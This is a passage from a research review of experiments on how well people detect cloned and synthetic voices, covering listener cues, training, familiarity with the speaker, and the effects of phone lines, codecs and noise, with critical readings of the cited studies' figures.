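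Lavan's listeners did much worse than those of Barrington and colleagues, who had a d′ of about 0.7 with the same company's instant cloning tool. The way the clips were prepared helps explain the gap. Lavan and colleagues gave their cloning tool more audio and regenerated clips that had obvious faults. They also removed background noise, breaths and silences from the real recordings and avoided readings with mistakes. Listeners can only use differences between real and cloned clips, so cleaning up the real speech makes the clones about as hard to detect as improving the clones would. The results therefore represent polished voice-overs well, but are less representative of ordinary speech, which includes breaths.

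The first column of the table may be the most useful for interpreting other studies. The 40 human recordings were identical in all three experiments, yet listeners judged them human between 62% and 81% of the time, depending on which fakes surrounded them. Lavan and colleagues suspect that convincing clones made listeners second-guess themselves. Müller and Choong attribute the fall in accuracy on real clips in the 2026 web game to growing distrust, but better fakes in the game could have caused it in the same way, even if players were no more distrustful in daily life.

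Recognising a voice as artificial also doesn't stop people from trusting it. Before Lavan's listeners knew that any of the voices were synthetic, they rated the generic AI voices slightly more trustworthy than the human ones (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100) and much more dominant.

### Why averages across generators mislead

In the experiment with all three kinds of voice, listeners caught 61% of the generic voices and 30% of the clones. A single figure for "AI voices" would be 45%, which is far from both rates, and with twice as many generic voices in the test it would be 51%. The two rates differed this much even though both kinds of voice were products of one company, tested in the same month on the same people.

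Differences in the studies' real recordings and listeners also make the pooled figure harder to interpret. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in the summer of 2022. One group in each country judged 15 real and 15 fake clips in its own language. The fakes came from a Tacotron 2 system with a neural vocoder. Average accuracy was 50.6% in the United States, 51.7% in China and 59.2% in Germany.

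The table compares these results with the newer ones, showing how often listeners accepted each kind of clip as human and the d′ calculated from those two rates.

| Study and fakes | Real clips accepted | Fakes accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, United States | 74% | 72% | 0.04 |
| Frank, China | 58% | 55% | 0.08 |
| Frank, Germany | 77% | 59% | 0.51 |
| Barrington, ElevenLabs clones | 67% | 39% | 0.73 |
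| Müller and Choong, commercial services | 64% | 39% | 0.65 |
| Lavan, generic ElevenLabs voices | 72% | 39% | 0.86 |
| Lavan, ElevenLabs clones | 72% | 70% | 0.06 |

Frank and colleagues suspect that the Germans did better because the German fakes were worse. The fakes sounded more robotic and noisier to the researchers, though they did not test this. The advantage was largest among young Germans, and the oldest did little better than chance. In the United States and China, where nearly everyone was guessing, age made hardly any difference.

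In 2022, American listeners accepted as real 72% of fakes from an older kind of system, but four years later Müller and Choong's players accepted only about a quarter of fakes from that kind. The systems in the two studies were not identical, and the listeners differed greatly. Frank and colleagues used a survey panel meant to resemble the population, whereas the players had chosen to play a detection game and learned the answer after every clip. We therefore can't conclude from the first three rows that Tacotron 2 is more convincing than ElevenLabs, or from the last row that listeners have got worse since 2022.

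In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), Diel, Lalgi and colleagues combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Participants' accuracy was 62.08% for audio and 55.54% across audio, images, text and video. Other papers often quote the audio figure, but it is based on only eight results, and its 95% confidence interval is 38% to 83%.

The preprint, *As good as chance*, says that people are consistently at chance level for all four media. The published abstract says more carefully that performance was not significantly above chance. The interval is wide enough to include both 50% and 80%. Its width mostly reflects disagreement among the eight results, which is what one would expect if some experiments used crude fakes and others good ones. Diel and colleagues also calculated an odds ratio, another way of summarising the same kind of data, which put audio at 45%. The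 two pooled figures fall on opposite sides of 50%, which is another reason not to treat either as the definitive human score. Their search ended in October 2024, before Barrington and Lavan published.

### Clips with only a few synthetic words

A forger can also replace only a word or two of a genuine recording. Alali and Theodorakopoulos (2025), in *Partial Fake Speech Attacks in the Real World Using Deepfake Audio*, made such clips with Tortoise, an open-source system that cloned each speaker from six seconds of speech, and smoothed the joins by hand. The listeners were 148 native English speakers, who heard ten clips and classified each as real, fake or partly fake.

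Only 16% of answers were right for altered clips of unknown speakers, and 17.5% for altered clips of Donald Trump. (The paper's introduction and detailed results give these figures, but a later sentence swaps them.) Random guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time. However, answering "fake" for an altered clip was marked wrong, even though the listener had heard that something was off.

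| Clip | "Real" | "Fake" | "Partly fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown speaker, altered | 34% | 48% | 18% |
| Another unknown speaker, altered | 12% | 74% | 14% |
| Trump, altered | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Trump, altered differently | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Unknown speaker, genuine | 53% | 23% | 24% |
| Trump, genuine | 76% | 12% | 12% |

Most people rejected the altered clips of unknown speakers, in one case by 88% to 12%, but nearly half also rejected the genuine clip of an unknown speaker. They could not tell that only part of each altered clip was fake, and they chose "partly fake" more often for the genuine clip than for either altered one. The altered clips of Trump mostly passed as real. With one or two clips in each category, it is impossible to tell whether the cause was Trump's voice or the particular words that the researchers replaced.

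Detectors also have trouble with these clips unless they have been trained on similar ones. Alali and Theodorakopoulos retrained three detectors on speech that included partly fake clips. The one designed to find short synthetic segments had an equal error rate of 64.6% before retraining and 3.7% after. The two designed for wholly synthetic recordings had rates of 18.7% and 50.2% after retraining, the latter no better than guessing.

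### The cues listeners cite

Gohsen and colleagues sort the signs that listeners mention into four groups:

- artefacts, such as background noise, echo and poor recording quality
- inflection, which covers intonation, emotion and whether the voice sounds monotonous or robotic
- pronunciation, including accents, stutters and filler words
- rhythm, meaning pace, pauses and breathing

Barrington and colleagues' listeners most often named inflection, breathing and background noise when they judged whether a voice was real. In an experiment by San Segundo and colleagues, Spanish and Japanese speakers likewise relied on intonation, rhythm, breathing and laughter.

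A cue helps only if it differs between real and fake clips and listeners interpret it correctly. Barrington and colleagues compared the cues used by the best and worst fifths of their listeners, about 60 people in each group. Inflection was the most popular cue in both groups, so simply listening for it did not separate good listeners from poor ones. The worst fifth relied just as much on breathing. A modern synthesiser can produce breaths, which are natural to take as a sign of a living speaker.

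Listeners mentioned background noise 79 times across the two tasks. The researchers found no sign that it affected performance and advise people to ignore it, which makes sense for phone calls, since any caller may have noise behind them. Good and poor listeners alike often mentioned pauses, which fits what Mai and colleagues had found.

The best fifth of listeners did mention the pace of speech more often. Barrington and colleagues conclude that pace and accent may still be effective signs of a clone, but the evidence for accent comes from the identity task, in which good listeners used it to tell speakers apart. Distinguishing people from machines is a different skill, and accents regularly misled Warren and colleagues' participants when they tried to do it. The evidence for pace comes from listeners' own reports, and some may have listened for it without saying so.

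Hesitations can mislead listeners even more. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, asked 22 people to judge 16 short scam pitches. Two hired men recorded half of them, and two voices from the commercial service Play.ht read the same scripts for the other half. The scripts included "uh", "um", pauses and repetitions. Most listeners took six of the eight machine clips for human and five of the eight human clips for machine. They cited pauses, fillers, cadence and emotion as reasons for their answers, often with moderate to high confidence.

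Average accuracy was 37.5%, which is worse than guessing. The paper also reports a d′ near zero, although an unbiased listener with 37.5% accuracy would have a d′ of about −0.6. The experiment is weak evidence that people are generally worse than chance at detecting synthetic speech, because it used only two human voices, and both men were reading hesitations from a page, which may well have sounded artificial. It does seem safe to conclude that a forger can type in the hesitations that people take as proof of a human speaker.

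### Teaching people what to listen for

If listeners rely on the wrong cues, it might help to teach them better ones. Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues (2024), in *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features*, tried this with students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Sociolinguists on the team had studied 344 real and fake clips and picked out five cues:

- pitch that is unusually high, low or unstable
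- pauses that are missing, misplaced or the wrong length
- the small burst of air in consonants such as *p* and *t*
- an audible breath, as a possible sign of a real speaker
- overall sound quality, such as a tinny or compressed sound

The same cues had already made detectors more accurate when the researchers added them to the training data as labels.

Nine classes with 264 students took part, and about 130 students finished every stage. Six classes received a 15- to 20-minute lesson on the cues, with examples to practise on. The three control classes read an online article about audio deepfakes. Everyone judged the same 20 clips as "real", "fake" or "unsure" a month before the lesson or article and again a month after.

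The lesson reduced students' "unsure" answers by two percentage points, but their accuracy rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. Students who had only read the article became four points more accurate, a statistically significant gain that came mainly from real clips. Gohsen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that training helps, but its results don't show that the lesson helped.

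Bhalli and colleagues also followed up the clips that trained students had first marked "unsure". After the lesson, the students correctly identified 85% of the fakes among these clips but only about 20% of the real ones. That is roughly what we'd expect if they had learned to answer "fake" when in doubt, which raised their scores because 16 of the test's 20 clips were fake.

This was a weak test of cue training in some respects. The control group had only 32 students, and with only four real clips, its ten-point gain on real speech amounts to less than half a clip per student. The clips also came from older collections, so the experts may have taught the students the faults of systems that few fraudsters would now use. A longer course on current clones might do better.

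Other kinds of help have improved audio detection only modestly at best. Mai and colleagues gave listeners five labelled examples, which barely improved their scores. Diel and colleagues found that people averaged 65% accuracy with aids such as feedback, software support or exaggerated fakes, but the benefit was clearest for video.

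## Experiments on familiarity with the speaker

Teaching people what to listen for has barely improved their scores, but people who know the speaker can compare a clip with the voice they remember. Fraudsters often imitate people their victims know, so it matters whether this comparison helps. Researchers have tested this with clones of politicians, celebrities, newsreaders, a professor and a few acquaintances. Some studies found that familiarity helped a lot, others found no benefit, and one preliminary study suggests that it made detection worse.

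### Strangers and famous voices

*Hello, It's Me* (Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues, 2021) reported the largest benefit from familiarity. Two hundred Americans, recruited online, heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person had spoken both. In some pairs, one clip was a clone made from 30 seconds of speech with SV2TTS, an open-source system that combines Tacotron 2 and WaveNet. Some of the speakers were strangers. Listeners became familiar with four others through a single clip of each, 30 seconds to two minutes long. The last two were Donald Trump and Michelle Obama, whose voices more than 90% of the listeners had heard before.

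| Speaker | Two real clips: "different people" | Real clip and clone: "different people" | Real clip and clone: "same person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0% | 50.0% | 17.3% |
| Heard briefly | 12.9% | 50.3% | 18.5% |
| Famous | 6.9% | 79.9% | 4.1% |

Wenger and colleagues summarise the third column as about 50% accuracy for unfamiliar voices and nearly 80% for familiar ones, and other researchers have repeated those numbers as detection rates. But the listeners were asked whether the two voices belonged to the same person, so someone who took the clone for a human impressionist would also have answered "different people". The 50% figure for unfamiliar voices also doesn't mean that listeners were guessing, because they could answer "not sure", and only about one in six thought the clone and the real speaker were the same person.

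Responses to the genuine pairs show how much familiarity really helped. Counting "different people" as a hit for a clone and as a false alarm for two real clips gives a d′ of about 1.1 for the briefly heard voices and 2.3 for the famous ones, a large difference. The calculation does not work for strangers, because nobody answered "different people" for a genuine pair. The strangers' clips came from a collection of sentences read in a studio, so two recordings of one person probably matched unusually well.

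Listening to a speaker for a minute or two did not help people reject clones, which fits the earlier finding that people learn new voices poorly from short samples. Wenger and colleagues also cite a study from six years before theirs, in which listeners rejected about half of the clones regardless of how well they knew the speaker, even when the speaker was famous. They suggest that the public had since become more aware of synthetic speech, but the cloning tool had also changed, so awareness may not explain the difference.

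### A professor cloned for his students and colleagues

Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, cloned the voice of a professor at their university in Offenburg. They trained Tacotron 2 on about three hours of his speech, half of it from Zoom lectures, and had the clone say things he had never said, such as an instruction to enter an A+ as a grade. In an online survey, 102 people judged ten real clips and eleven fakes.

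According to the abstract, only 37% of listeners on average could tell the professor's real voice from the fake one. About half of the listeners belonged to a mixed group, and roughly two thirds of that group did not know his voice. Gohsen and colleagues repeat the 37% figure in their review as if all the listeners had known him.

The percentages in the paper match the share of clips that a majority of each group labelled correctly, not individual accuracy. The 37% is the average of those shares, weighted by group size. The table gives the underlying counts, with the paper's "real" and "fake" labels swapped back because the counts otherwise don't add up to ten real clips and eleven fakes.

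| Group | People | Fakes the majority identified | Real clips the majority identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew the professor in person | 14 | 7 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Students who knew him from online lectures | 19 | 6 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| Colleagues and faculty members | 17 | 3 of 11 | 5 of 10 |
| Others, mostly strangers to him | 52 | 3 of 11 | 4 of 10 |

The two groups of students did better than the strangers, as one would expect if familiarity helps. But the professor's colleagues caught no more fakes than the strangers. Barnekow et al. suggest that the students had better hearing, were more motivated and knew more about computing. They also suspect that some people ignored the request to hear each clip only once.

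The largest group judged most of the real clips fake and most of the fake clips real, which unfamiliarity with the voice would not by itself produce. The audio processing may explain it. The researchers had recorded the real clips with a professional microphone, so they added random noise, reverberation and other distortion to stop people from judging by sound quality. Some participants said afterwards that they had relied on noise, reverberation or a tinny sound because they could hear no difference in the speech itself. The 37% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people fall for a clone of someone they know. The gap between groups amounts to three or four clips of one man's voice.

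### Language, speaking style and Spanish celebrities

In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), a team from Madrid and Tokyo, tested three influences together. They played 80 clips of about ten seconds to 28 native Spanish speakers, 24 of whom knew no Japanese. Half of the clips were in Spanish and half in Japanese, and in each language half came from audiobooks and half from interviews with celebrities.

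For every real clip, the researchers used ElevenLabs and one to two minutes of other speech to make a clone that spoke the same words. They generated at least three versions of each clone and kept the one that at least three judges agreed on. Two linguists corrected the automatic transcripts before cloning, which should have restored some of the hesitations that Barrington and colleagues may have lost. Listeners labeled each clip natural or artificial and received no feedback.

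| Clips | Real clips called natural | Clones called artificial | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish interviews | 77.5% | 71.1% | 74.5% | 1.31 |
| Japanese interviews | 65.5% | 48.9% | 57.7% | 0.37 |
| Spanish audiobooks | 62.6% | 51.4% | 57.5% | 0.36 |
| Japanese audiobooks | 51.8% | 53.6% | 52.7% | 0.14 |

Average accuracy was 60.2%, but people did fairly well in one condition and little better than guessing in the other three. Language and speaking style both had significant effects, and the d′ column, calculated from the published rates, suggests that the effect of style depends on the language. In Spanish, d′ was almost a full point higher for interviews than for audiobooks, while in Japanese it was only about a quarter of a point higher. López-Jareño and colleagues had expected interviews to be easier because synthesisers reproduce hesitations, filled pauses and broken-off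 words poorly. Listeners probably need to know the language to notice that these sound wrong.

This result supports the view that unscripted clones are easier to detect, which Barrington and colleagues' inconsistent tables left in doubt. However, the interviews always came in the second half of the test, and only they featured celebrities, so clip order and the speakers' fame could each have contributed.

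The researchers point out that ElevenLabs may clone Japanese better or worse than Spanish. Results from Spanish listeners alone can't separate that from the effect of not knowing the language. *Human perception of audio deepfakes: the role of language and speaking style* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports results from 26 native Japanese speakers, so each language has both native and foreign listeners. The 54 people averaged 59.11% and again scored better on real clips than on clones. If the 28 Spanish speakers are the same people as before, the Japanese speakers averaged about 58%, so neither group was much better overall.

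For the Spanish interviews, listeners also said whether they knew each celebrity's voice. They were right 76.7% of the time for familiar voices and 73.9% for unfamiliar ones, which was not a significant difference. López-Jareño and colleagues conclude that knowing the real voice doesn't substantially improve detection, but the sample is too small to support that. At most, 28 people each judged 20 such clips, giving 560 answers. Even if these were split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar voices and every answer were independent, the margin of error on the 2.8-point difference would be about seven points, so familiarity could have raised accuracy by nearly ten points or lowered it by about four.

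The comparison also combines accuracy on real clips and clones. If people who know a celebrity accept more clips of both kinds, their overall accuracy could stay the same while more clones fool them, which would be the important change for anyone worried about fraud. The listeners also reported for themselves whether they knew each voice. If a clone sounded little like its target, a fan might have said they did not know the voice, which would move an easy fake into the unfamiliar group.

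### Presidents, newsreaders and a YouTuber

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, mainly using speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In most of the experiments, half the speeches were fabricated. In the first experiment, 501 people were right 57% of the time when they read a transcript, 81% when they heard the audio and about 86% when they also saw the video. Knowing what the two men were likely to say evidently helped very little, while hearing their voices helped a lot.

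These participants knew that half of the speeches were fake, and after each one they were told whether it was real. The first experiment also used an older set of fakes, probably voiced by impressionists. For the second, the researchers made new fake videos, some with a voice actor and some with text-to-speech trained on the presidents' voices. Viewers identified 83% of the voice-actor fakes and 72% of the text-to-speech fakes, and judged 86% of the real videos to be real. That gives a d′ of about 2.0 for the voice-actor fakes and 1.7 for the text-to-speech fakes.

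A d′ of 1.7 is far higher than the 0.7 that Barrington and colleagues' listeners scored with strangers' voices. But the viewers could also watch the speakers' lips, and Groh and colleagues had no comparison group of people who didn't know Trump and Biden, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from familiarity. López-Jareño and colleagues cite Groh and colleagues for the claim that audio deepfakes deceive people up to 87% of the time in the real world. That seems backwards, since 87% is the share of fake videos that people correctly identified in the first experiment.

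Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, reports preliminary findings from 120 listeners in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. The listeners identified 63% of the AI-generated clips when the apparent speaker was Trump, and about 73% when it was Linus Sebastian, a YouTube technology presenter with a much smaller following. McVean suggests that familiarity may make people worse at detection, because a known voice brings up opinions about its owner. One listener decided that a clip must be the real Trump because the speaker was an "idiot".

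I find the explanation plausible, but two speakers are too few to test it, because one clone may have been better than the other. The article also gives no scores for the genuine clips, so listeners may have been more inclined to call clips of Sebastian fake without being better at telling genuine clips from fakes.

Listeners in Alali and Theodorakopoulos's study mostly accepted both the altered and the genuine clips of Trump, so they seem to have leaned towards answering "real" for a well-known voice.

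Gohsen and colleagues cloned four British and American newsreaders, using at least an hour of each person's speech to train Tortoise. Their 30 participants first heard a real clip of about 15 seconds from each newsreader, then judged whether other clips were real or fake. In the audio-only tests, they correctly identified 70% of the real clips and 63% of the cloned ones (d′ of about 0.9). Some explained their answers by saying that a clip sounded similar to or different from the voice they remembered. The study had no unfamiliar speakers, so it doesn't show whether this comparison helped them.

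A test with an even more recognisable voice is under way. In August 2026 the University of York announced that members of the public would compare genuine recordings of Sir Michael Caine with a licensed ElevenLabs clone of his voice (*Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research*, 2026). The researchers at York and Southampton want to find linguistic "tells" of authenticity. They had published no results by early December.

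### Voices learned in the laboratory

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about which listeners know which speakers by teaching everyone the same voices. Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, taught listeners to recognise four German men from their voices, faces and names, and continued with 25 people who had learned them well. In a brain scanner, these listeners heard blocks of one real sentence followed by twelve others, and judged whether each of the twelve came from the same man. In some blocks, all twelve were clones made with an older voice conversion method.

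Listeners matched real test sentences to the right speaker 87% of the time, and clones to the man they imitated 69% of the time. The drop shows that the clones had lost part of the speakers' identity, but it does not directly measure how many listeners noticed a fake. When the same listeners had to match the words instead of the speaker, they did about equally well with real speech (90%) and clones (89%).

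Acoustic measurements suggest that the clones kept each man's average pitch and the way it varied, but differed from the real voices in timbre, speaking rate and the tiny irregularities of pitch that occur in natural speech. A listener who knows only roughly how high a man's voice is would miss these differences.

The scans showed that parts of the auditory cortex, which processes sound, responded more strongly to clones than to real voices, whether people were judging the speaker or the words. The nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, was less active when people tried to identify the speaker of a clone than in any other condition.

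Roswandowitz and colleagues interpret the second pattern as a response to a voice that lacks the familiar person's identity. However, people did badly only in that condition, so activity in the region may have reflected how well they did the task. A difference in a scan also cannot show that listeners could act on it, since these people still matched most of the clones to the right man.

### Acquaintances and friends

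Only a few experiments have used clones of people the listeners knew personally. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, recorded four women, two acquaintances of the listeners and two strangers, reading short Mandarin sentences as statements and as questions. They cloned voices with a conversion model designed for singing. Seventeen listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same woman had spoken both.

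Accuracy was 91.7% for pairs of real clips and 85.1% for pairs that contained a clone. Familiarity had no significant effect on accuracy, but people responded faster to familiar voices and rated familiar pairs as less alike (3.56 against 3.93 on a seven-point scale). Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that listeners judge voices they know more precisely. However, the ratings include pairs of clips from two different people, so the lower scores may have little to do with clones.

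Intonation also affected how well listeners matched speakers. When both clips were real, they did better on questions than on statements, but this advantage disappeared when one clip was a clone. The experiment was a pilot that used clones of only two women, one familiar and one unfamiliar, so any difference between familiar and unfamiliar clones, or the lack of one, could come from those two voices.

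*Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices* (Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan, 2025) studied a situation closer to a family-emergency scam. The researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of adults who knew each other. Forty-seven of them rated clones and recordings of their own voice and their friend's for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. People who knew the voices generally rated the clones lower than the recordings, while the strangers tended to prefer the clones.

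Friends seem to notice something in a voice clone that strangers miss, or at least to be more bothered by it. But Rosi and colleagues asked listeners for their impressions, and a listener can rate a voice as less trustworthy without deciding that it is synthetic. A friend who heard the same oddness on the phone might conclude that the caller was ill or upset.

Familiarity can also affect how well people recognize emotions in cloned speech. In *A barrier or a booster?* (2026), a study of emotional speech in Mandarin, listeners identified happiness more accurately in clones of familiar speakers, but familiarity did not improve accuracy for other emotions.

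### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the listeners' task. Wenger, Roswandowitz, Zhou and their colleagues asked listeners who was speaking, while Barnekow, López-Jareño, McVean and Groh asked whether a clip was genuine. Knowing a voice helps directly with identifying the speaker, since a poor likeness will sound wrong. It helps with judging whether a clip is genuine only if the clone's faults clash with something the listener knows about the speaker, since anyone can hear other faults, such as a metallic buzz, without knowing the voice.

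The quality of the clones probably matters even more. Only 17% of Wenger's listeners thought that a stranger's clone and the real stranger were the same person, while Barrington and colleagues' listeners accepted ElevenLabs clones 83% of the time. The SV2TTS clones were so weak that, when Wenger and colleagues used one in a live interview, they usually told people beforehand that the speaker was unwell. People who knew Trump's voice had many flaws to notice in such a clone. Listeners have fewer flaws to notice when a clone of a familiar voice is nearly right, which may be why the Spanish study, with better clones, found so small an advantage. This is a guess, because the two studies also differ in language, task and listeners. Testing it would require playing good and bad clones of the same familiar people to one group.

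Several of the studies also used very few voices. Wenger's familiar speakers were two celebrities, Barnekow's was one professor, and McVean compared clones of two people. Some people are easier to clone than others, and with two speakers that difference can look like an effect of familiarity, however many listeners take part. López-Jareño and colleagues used ten Spanish celebrities but had only 28 listeners.

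Most people have heard a politician only in speeches and interviews, but they know how a relative's voice varies from day to day. A forger can also find hours of a politician's speech online but may have only a short voice message from a private person. Both differences should make clones of relatives easier to detect than clones of celebrities, so experiments with famous voices may understate how well parents can detect clones of their children.

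However, a listener who recognises the voice may stop listening critically. A student in Wenger's live interview found the voice "pretty weird" but went along with it because they trusted both interviewers. People in a listening test are usually on their guard, so even if familiarity helps them a lot there, it might not help on a call.

An experiment could settle much of this by recruiting many pairs of friends or relatives, cloning everyone's voice, and asking each person to judge real and cloned clips of their own friend or relative and of other people's. Each voice would then be familiar to some listeners and unfamiliar to others, so differences between voices would cancel out. Rosi and colleagues already used most of this design and would only have needed to add the question "Is this a recording of a real person?" In her article, McVean says that her next studies will test clones of listeners'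 family members and friends.

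## Experiments on phone lines, compression and noise

A cloned voice of a friend or relative would usually reach its victim by phone, but most listeners in the experiments so far heard clean recordings. Engineers use the term "channel" for everything that happens to a voice on its way to the listener. The channel can remove the faults that reveal a fake, and it can add faults that make real speech sound synthetic.

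### What a channel does to a voice

A phone line's narrow band cuts off much of the hiss in *s* and *f*, along with many of the faults that vocoders leave, so real speakers sound muffled. Phone systems also tend to sample sound 8,000 times a second, which can't capture anything above 4,000 hertz, while most detectors are built for 16,000 samples a second.

Codecs, the programs that compress sound for sending or storage, discard further detail. Speech measured 16,000 times a second takes 256 kilobits per second uncompressed. The mobile standard GSM uses 13, and a later mobile codec can drop to 4.75 on a poor connection. To reach these rates, the phone describes each short slice of speech with a few numbers for its pitch and resonances, and the receiving phone rebuilds a voice from them. Even a real caller's voice is therefore partly reconstructed by a machine and can sound thin or metallic.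 MP3 and other codecs for music and video files drop the detail that people are least likely to miss, much of it at high frequencies.

A neural codec rebuilds speech with the same kind of decoder that codec language models use, so real speech that has passed through a neural codec carries some of the traces found in synthetic speech. Synthetic speech from another kind of generator gains the codec's traces in addition to its own when it passes through.

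Internet calls send sound in small packets, and some never arrive. The gaps, and the software's attempts to fill them, disturb the rhythm that listeners use to judge a voice and can make a real person stutter like a faulty synthesiser. Background noise fills the quiet moments in which listeners might hear a faint buzz. *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy*, a 2016 paper, predicted that noise would mask the small differences between human and synthetic speech. Room echo smears each sound into the next, and *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that echo and background sounds can hide the fine timing of speech. Noise can also make real speakers seem synthetic, as it did when some of Warren and colleagues' listeners thought the noise came from a computer.

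### People and a detector over the same simulated phone line

Phone lines make natural voices harder to tell apart. In *Human vs Machine Spoofing Detection on Wideband and Narrowband Data*, Wester, Wu and Yamagishi (2015) tested whether phone lines also make synthetic voices harder to detect. Thirty people heard full-quality clips, and 30 others heard clips limited to the narrow band of a simulated phone line. Each person judged 65 real and 65 fake clips in a soundproof booth with good headphones. The fakes came from 13 systems, all older than the neural generators in the later ASVspoof challenges. An older, feature-based type of detector also judged both versions.

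| Errors | Listeners, full quality | Listeners, phone | Detector, full quality | Detector, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips called fake | 12.5% | 19.6% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Fakes called real | 8.4% | 12.5% | 7.8% | 6.1% |
| Fakes called real, leaving out MaryTTS | 8.5% | 13.0% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

Over the phone, listeners caught fewer fakes and rejected more real speech. Their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 2.5 to 2.0, while their slight bias towards answering "fake" hardly changed. They missed the most fakes from a system that only changed the balance between low and high frequencies in a real recording. They accepted 27% of its output as real at full quality and 41% over the phone.

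The detector missed 98% of the fakes from MaryTTS, which joins fragments of real recordings, but only 48% after the phone filter. This large drop obscures the results for the other twelve systems, so the last row, calculated from the published rates, leaves MaryTTS out. For those twelve, the detector's rate of missed fakes rose about ninefold after filtering and the listeners' by about half. The listeners' rate rose more in percentage points, because the detector started with almost no errors. After filtering, the detector still missed far fewer fakes than the listeners did.

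These listeners did much better than most listeners in later studies. The fakes were cruder, and everyone first heard five labelled examples of each kind. In a pilot at full quality without examples, 20 people accepted 31.6% of the fakes as real.

### Newer fakes in a restaurant, on a mobile phone and on a bad internet call

Terblanche, Harrison and Gully (2021), in *Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech*, used three generators from the 2019 ASVspoof challenge: A10, which listeners had barely been able to tell from real people, and the less convincing A07 and A08. They analysed answers from 165 listeners, who each judged 32 clips knowing that some were fake. A quarter of the clips were clean, a quarter had the noise of a crowded restaurant, a quarter had gone through a mobile codec at 4.75 kilobits per second, and a quarter had gone through a Zoom call on a badly damaged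 connection. Listeners read on the page which of these situations to imagine.

| Channel | Real speech called human | A07 and A08 called human | A10 called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | About 80% | About 20% | About 80% |
| Restaurant noise | About 90% | About 45% | 88% |
| Mobile phone | Less often than A10, with wide disagreement | Similar to noise | Most often of all |
| Internet call with losses | Under 50% | Least often | Under 50%, but above real speech |

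In the restaurant, people accepted more fakes and more real speech as human. Calculated from these rounded figures, d′ for the two weaker systems was about 1.7 in clean audio and 1.4 in noise. The bias changed more, from neutral to a clear lean towards "human" (c of about 0.6). Listeners who knew they were hearing a noisy restaurant probably blamed the noise for anything odd. On the damaged internet call, by contrast, they judged even real people to be machines more often than not. Terblanche and colleagues suggest that the glitches sounded like what listeners expected from a fake.

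Poor audio quality can shift errors in different directions. In Wester and colleagues' test, the phone band lowered the hit rate and raised the false-alarm rate, restaurant noise lowered both, and lost packets raised both. Listeners judged speech from the generator A10 to be human at least as often as real speech in every channel, so they showed no ability to detect it that poor audio could reduce.

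Raw accuracy is misleading here because three quarters of the clips were fake, so a person who answered "fake" every time would have scored 75%. Listeners gave the most correct answers on the damaged internet call, where they labeled nearly everything synthetic. The overall accuracy of 56% is misleading for the same reason. The channels were also close to worst cases, because the researchers set the software to drop incoming frames with a probability of 85% and picked passages with obvious damage.

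Terblanche and colleagues did not test a detector, but they proposed comparing detectors with listeners in future work. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison with current voice clones. Bhatti and colleagues made their scam pitches with a recent commercial service, but did not play them over a phone channel.

### Poor fakes, good headphones

A channel affects real and fake voices alike, but noise or distortion in only the fake helps the listener. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the fake's quality in the second of two experiments in *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*. They cloned six Czech and six Slovak speakers with YourTTS and deliberately kept clones with noise and distortion. The survey offered each of 85 people, mostly students of technical subjects, 14 pairs of recordings. Each pair contained a real recording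 and a clone of the same speaker saying the same words, and the listener had to pick the clone.

The researchers scored each clone from 0 to 100%. Similarity to the target speaker, measured by speaker-recognition software, counted for 40% of the score. PESQ, a standard estimate of how good speech would sound to phone users, counted for another 40%, and how closely the clone's spectrum matched the real recording counted for 20%.

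| Quality score of the clone | Pairs in which listeners picked the clone |
|---|---|
| 20–35% | 88.2% |
| 38–53% | 87.9% |
| 53–68% | 86.5% |
| 72–85% | 85.0% |

Accuracy was only three points lower for the best clones than for the worst. Either the score misses much of what listeners use to identify a clone, or even good clones from this system are easy to spot when compared directly with the real recording. Malinka and colleagues found no quality level beyond which detection became impossible, because at least one person recognised each clone. That is a weak test, since a person who guesses picks the clone in half of the pairs.

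Accuracy varied more with the playback device. People with headphones were right 91.5% of the time and people with loudspeakers about 81%. On the usual assumptions, that corresponds to about 83% and 73% on single clips. Headphones may well let people hear small faults, but participants used whatever device they had, so headphone users may have differed in other ways. For example, men scored 93.9% and women 77.2%, and the 16 people who had never heard of deepfakes scored 67%. Any of these groups could have used headphones more or less often than the rest.

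In Terblanche and colleagues' test, headphones helped with the two weaker generators, but people who used loudspeakers were better at catching A10. The researchers could not explain this. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues tested listeners on the synthetic speech of the 2019 ASVspoof challenge but not on its replayed recordings, because they expected uncontrolled differences in headphones to make the results hard to interpret.

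Malinka and colleagues warn that people may take the loss of sound quality in a call or voice message as a sign of a fake. Listeners who learn that fakes sound poor will distrust callers with a bad connection.

### Detectors on phone lines and compressed files

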